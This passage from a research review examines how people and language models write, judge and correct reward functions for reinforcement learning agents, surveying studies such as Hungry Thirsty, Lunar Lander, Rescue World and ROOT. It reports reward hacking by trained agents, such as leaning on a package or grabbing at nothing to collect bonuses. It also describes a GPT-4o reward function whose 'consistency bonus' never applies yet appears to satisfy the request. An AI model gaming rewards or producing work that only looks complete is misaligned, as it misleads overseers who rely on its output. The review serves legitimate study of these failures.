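Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this problem in the learned rewards that companies use to train chatbots. Such rewards tend to favour long answers. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with a penalty on length:

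r − λ × (number of tokens)/100

Here r is the learned reward, a token is a word or part of one, and λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change in both.

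The experiment clearly supports the worry that fixing one flaw can cause another. It is weaker evidence for Lamparth and colleagues' description of optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A model under pressure to be brief may drop "I'm not certain, but" to save tokens. It may also lose accuracy because it has less room to work out the answer. Lamparth and colleagues count any such case as substitution if another irrelevant feature shifts and the true reward doesn't improve, whatever the mechanism.

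They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of recorded answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward is known. In their proof, the recorded answers, the reward and the fix stay the same, but the outcome ranges from success to harm depending on the model before training. To tell these cases apart, it is enough to measure the true reward and the other irrelevant features in the behaviour of agents trained before and after the fix. They surveyed 30 published methods for fixing reward biases and found none for which all of that evidence was reported.

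These proofs cover models that give a single answer and are penalised during training for moving too far from their starting point. Most agents trained on reward code meet neither condition. The definitions apply to any numerical reward, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on code that a language model revises.

Wang and colleagues' DoorKey run comes closest to testing whether refinement removes the biases. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for moving further right than before, then added more exploration bonuses, and later removed those. Success rose at every stage. A new exploit that stops an agent from reaching the goal lowers the success rate, so even crude feedback exposes it. Leaning on the package didn't lower the success rate, and jerky arm movements or neglect of a group of mothers wouldn't either, unless someone had chosen to measure them.

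## Studies of people writing, judging and correcting rewards

A person who watches a trained agent can notice a fault that no score measures, such as a robot leaning its torso on a package. People also wrote nearly all reward functions until recently, so a language model's error rate should be compared with theirs. The studies of how well people notice such faults and write rewards are small, mostly with 11 to 30 participants, and nearly all the tasks are simulated.

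### Experts writing a reward of four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning train an agent on Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty on each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

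A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Assigning 0 to the two hungry states and 1 to the other two expresses the aim exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from these values, but 97% of the experts added shaping.

The team then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as well as possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 70%) had submitted a reward that ranks some worse behaviour above the best one.

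One expert's reward shows how this happens:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the four-by-four grid. Walking there without getting thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. Eating for about ten steps, until the agent gets thirsty, earns 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if the agent gets thirsty on the way out. Staying at the water earns 0.2 to 0.3 per step.

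This is the same mistake as Claude Haiku's forward-step bonus in DoorKey. The writer judged how good each state is and ignored how long the agent could stay in it. In the transcripts, 83% of the experts ranked states this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One expert who mentioned this said aloud that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

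The conditions were not ideal, because all but one of the experts were students, they had an hour, and their bonus depended on how well one trained agent did rather than on whether the reward was right in every layout. But the task was far simpler than controlling a robot hand, and the experts knew exactly what the agent was supposed to do.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their reward functions to a particular learning algorithm or its settings. Each of the 22 had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. The team trained new agents on every function each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. An expert counted as overfitting if, with any of these algorithms, another of their functions beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes.

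That threshold is only four steps per episode. Experts tried about four functions each, which gave a typical expert around nine chances to cross it, so noise may explain some of the 15 cases. The test also left out the algorithm the expert had chosen, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited that algorithm from a bad pick. But some cases are beyond doubt, such as the expert who abandoned a function that gave 138,092 hunger-free steps with one of the standard algorithms and submitted one that gave 1,031.

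In a separate experiment without participants, the team trained agents on 107 functions the experts had written, using four algorithms, and ranked the functions for each algorithm by how well the agents did. The correlation between the rankings for any two algorithms was between −0.08 and 0.25, so a function near the top with one algorithm could be near the bottom with another.

This also matters for language models. A search such as *Eureka* tests every draft reward function with the same algorithm and settings, so the winning draft may have scored best partly because of that choice of algorithm and settings.

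### Whether language models do worse

Booth and colleagues didn't test a language model, so comparisons between models and people have to come from other tasks. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. *Eureka* chose from hundreds of GPT-4's drafts per task, while the experts in Hungry Thirsty tried about four functions each. However, Ma and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned to make the human-written rewards work well, which put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

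Single drafts had more mixed results. They did about as well as hand-written rewards on most of *Text2Reward*'s robot-arm tasks and some of Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, but much worse on LavaGap and the larger DoorKey. People had tuned the hand-written rewards in the grid worlds, but not the drafts.

People and language models may also be good at different parts of designing a reward. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first round of drafts with the human-written reward and continued the search from there. On every task they chose, the result beat both the human reward and the search without it, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. Hungry Thirsty fits this explanation, since the experts had all the right variables but got the numbers wrong. The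 scissors task fits too, since DeepSeek's weak point was its choice of variables. The explanation is still a guess, because a search that starts from a complete, working function has an advantage no matter who wrote the function.

### Choosing between two reward functions

People might recognise a good reward function even if they can't write one. Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, again on Hungry Thirsty. Each participant made 12 choices between two reward functions, trying each time to pick the one that matched a domain expert's preferences. Experts in the earlier study had written most of the functions. Participants had the domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes and could watch the videos.

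For a third of the choices, participants saw only the two functions. For another third, they also saw each function's trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well the function agrees with the expert's ranking. For the rest, they saw the coefficient and a plot of where the rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better at avoiding hunger.

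| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Functions, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in correct choices and workload are statistically significant, but the time savings are not. Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance, although three others made no mistakes.

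The list of pairs makes the 65% look worse. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one function led to agents that avoided hunger for an average of 30 to 50 steps per episode, and the other led to agents that avoided it for only one or two. All 11 of the worse functions reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, and none of the better ones do. A participant who spotted this wrong sign could have got nearly every choice right. Most of these practitioners missed it, even though each function had only four numbers and videos of the task were shown beside it. Mistakes may be harder to spot in reward code from a language model, which can have a dozen terms and whose worst weight may have a sensible sign.

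The 93% is harder to interpret because participants could score well by picking the function with the higher coefficient. The figure therefore reflects the quality of the coefficient more than anyone's understanding of the rewards. Muslimani and colleagues also ranked the episodes by the number of hunger-free steps, which is the intended reward itself, instead of using a real expert's ranking. A person's ranking would contain mistakes, and the times in the table don't include the time needed to produce it.

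### Tuning eight weights

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, fixes the first of these problems. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of those pairs and tuned the eight weights of the game's reward function to match the researcher's choices. After every change, they saw each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

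Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient (standard error 18 points) and 20% of the time for the group without it (standard error 20 points). The five people in the group without it can only average 20% with a standard error of 20 points if one person's success rate is close to 100% and the other four are close to zero. So one person out of five produced a working reward without the coefficient, compared with perhaps four out of six with it.

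The difference is just significant at the usual threshold in the team's one-sided rank test (p = 0.042). The gap between the averages is about 1.6 standard errors, and one more success in the smaller group would have halved that gap. The effect is plausible, since the coefficient summarized 15 comparisons that the other group checked one by one, but it needs testing in a larger study.

The study gives stronger evidence that the task was hard. Participants with the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average, and those without it 50 times. About half of the participants ended up with a reward that failed, even though they all had advanced degrees, a complete list of the right features and examples of what the expert liked.

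### Typing corrections in plain language

With language models, people don't have to set reward weights themselves. The user who corrected the upside-down robot in *Text2Reward* just described the problem in words. Xie and colleagues report that such feedback cleared up ambiguous requests and raised success rates.

Ma and colleagues tried the same idea on a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person typed the feedback that *Eureka* normally generates automatically, describing the desired behaviour and what to correct. The resulting agent ran a bit slower than the one from the automatic search, but its gait was safer and more stable, as the person had asked.

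Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then watched one video of each agent, in random order, and a large majority preferred the slower one. The automatic search selected drafts by a fitness score, so nothing steered it toward that gait. The raters' preference shows that the score left out something people could see at once.

All twenty raters compared the same two agents. Their votes are good evidence that people prefer one gait to the other, but much weaker evidence of how often typed feedback would improve an agent. Measuring that would take many tasks and many people typing feedback. Both experiments also used early versions of GPT-4, and current models may turn the same comment into better code.

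In both cases, the person corrected something plainly visible and only had to mention it. Neither experiment tested whether a comment could fix a fault that appears only in unusual situations, or whether the rewritten code introduced new faults.

### Rating behaviour against a written request

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) is the most careful study of how people judge such agents. The team wanted agents that complete a task in a particular way. In one simulation, Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical supplies. It should finish all deliveries of one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying supplies. In another, Kitchen, an agent making a salad should chop the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce.

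GPT-4o wrote two kinds of reward for these preferences. A flat reward depends only on the current state and the agent's next movement. A hierarchical reward has two parts, one that scores the choice of the next subtask given the previous one, and one that scores movements within a subtask. (In Kitchen the movements were fixed, so only the first part applied.)

The difference matters in Rescue World because the right choice depends on the past. A robot standing empty-handed at the delivery point should fetch food if its last delivery was food, and medicine if it was medicine. If the state doesn't record the last delivery, a flat reward has to give the same number in both cases, however the request is worded.

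GPT-4o didn't flag the problem. One of its flat functions for Rescue World, printed in the paper, includes a "consistency bonus" for picking up the same type of supply as before. The code sets the last delivered type to −1, with a comment that the real value is "to be inferred from context". Presumably no supply has the code −1, so the bonus is never awarded. The function still runs, and a reader who skims the names would conclude that it covers the request.

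The team recruited 40 people online and kept the answers of 30, 15 for each simulation. Each rater read the preferences, watched four or six videos without knowing which kind of reward the agent had, and rated how well the behaviour matched the preferences from 1 to 5. Agents with hierarchical rewards averaged 4.76 for keeping to one type of supply, and agents with flat rewards averaged 2.42. The averages for the chopping order were 4.47 and 1.70. Safety ratings were similar for both kinds of reward, since a flat reward can depend on whether the robot is carrying something. Overall, the Rescue World agents averaged 4.64 with hierarchical rewards and 3.46 with flat ones.

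The team had also written the intended rewards by hand, so the raters' judgments can be checked against them. The table compares the share of policies that got the highest possible score on the intended reward with the share that got a perfect rating from everyone who watched them.

| Preference | Reward | Top score on intended reward | Perfect rating from all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supply type at a time | Flat | 12.5% | 12.5% |
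| | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Avoid danger zones | Flat | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Chopping order | Flat | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| | Hierarchical | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The raters were very accurate. Where the columns differ, the raters were stricter than the intended reward, so there is no sign that they approved bad behaviour. The raters and the reward very likely picked out the same policies, though equal percentages don't prove it. The sample is small, with 13 hierarchical policies in Rescue World and about three or four ratings for each.

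The study also made the raters' job about as easy as it could be. They had a short list of what to look for, and after each video they answered a question about what it showed, such as what order the deliveries were made in. They saw only agents that had completed the task. Even so, a quarter of the recruits failed the attention checks, which included questions on what the written preferences allowed. Some were probably hurrying, but people who use such a system may hurry too.

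It's also a limited test of the two kinds of reward, because the hierarchical functions received information that the flat ones lacked, and in Rescue World that information was essential. Kitchen is the fairer comparison, because a flat reward could express the chopping order. Only one of GPT-4o's flat functions did, so for this model at least, the form of the reward affected whether the code expressed a preference. A stronger model might write better flat functions.

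### When raters and measurements disagree

Some behaviours, such as a horse's canter, are easy to recognise but hard to define. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for writing rewards for these behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the trained agents, and the system keeps a record of every attempt so it can return to an earlier draft. On three gaits, removing that record cut the average score for correct leg movements from 51% to 11%. Removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%.

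The system is meant for behaviours that users specify, but no users took part in the search. The team wrote all the requests, and Gemini supplied the feedback. People took part only at the end, when they compared videos from *ROOT* with videos from five earlier methods and chose the better match to the request. They preferred *ROOT* in 51% to 63% of the comparisons in which they had a preference, depending on the gait. The lower figure is close to chance, and we can't tell how reliable the higher one is without the number of raters or votes.

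For a four-legged robot that had to crawl sideways like a crab, the leg movements from *ROOT* were correct 48% of the time on a measure based on foot contacts, compared with 65% for *Text2Reward*'s. Raters nevertheless preferred *ROOT* to the earlier methods taken together. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that foot contacts don't fully capture what people mean by the request. That is fair, because the measure requires legs on the same side to move together, while the request was only for "coordinated leg movements" and a low, stable body. The raters' preferences may therefore be a better guide than the measure to how well the robot did what was asked.

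The video models look unreliable on the trot, where the request specifies which legs should move together. Three of them, none used in the search, gave an average of 3.94 out of 5 to a trot from an earlier method called LAPP that scored 0% on the simulator's measure. This measure multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a single failure can bring it to zero, and the robot may have moved its legs correctly at the wrong speed. But 3.94 is a generous rating for a robot that failed completely on at least one of the four. Human raters didn't judge the trot, so nobody knows whether they would have overrated it too.

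### Faults that a video doesn't show

A viewer can only judge what happens in the video. If a policy fails badly in one episode out of 100, someone who watches five episodes has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.99⁵). They would need to watch about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance.

The experts in Hungry Thirsty faced a mild version of this problem. The program placed the food and water at random for each training run, and four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners, where most of the faulty rewards failed. Someone who trained a single agent on their final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing that reward tested with opposite corners. Listing the unusual situations and recording the agent in each would take much less work than watching hundreds of ordinary episodes.

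Good behaviour on video also doesn't prove that the code is sound, since a weak agent may not have found the flaw yet. Another flat function from the 2026 study, for a household robot that should alternate between apples and eggs, gives 5 points when the robot tries to pick up or put down an object. As printed, it doesn't check whether the attempt succeeds, so at the start of the task a robot could collect the bonus repeatedly by grabbing at nothing. Agents in this simulation averaged 12.3 on the team's combined score for the task and the preferences without any generated reward, but 3.3 with flat rewards, even though the team counted only policies that completed the task.

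None of these studies measured how well people find such flaws in code written by a language model. The participants either worked with weights in human-designed formulas or watched the resulting agents. The results with four and eight weights suggest that people would miss many flaws if they only read the code. Replaying a good attempt and checking how much reward each term gives, as in DoorKey, would probably help more.

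Harm to other people is even harder to notice, because those people may not appear in the recording. In the simulated health programme, a health worker who asked to favour low-income mothers and checked only the results for them would have missed the loss to educated mothers. To notice it, the worker would need to compare results under the old and new rewards for groups they hadn't mentioned. Nobody has yet shown health workers such comparisons and recorded which changes they notice and which they would accept.
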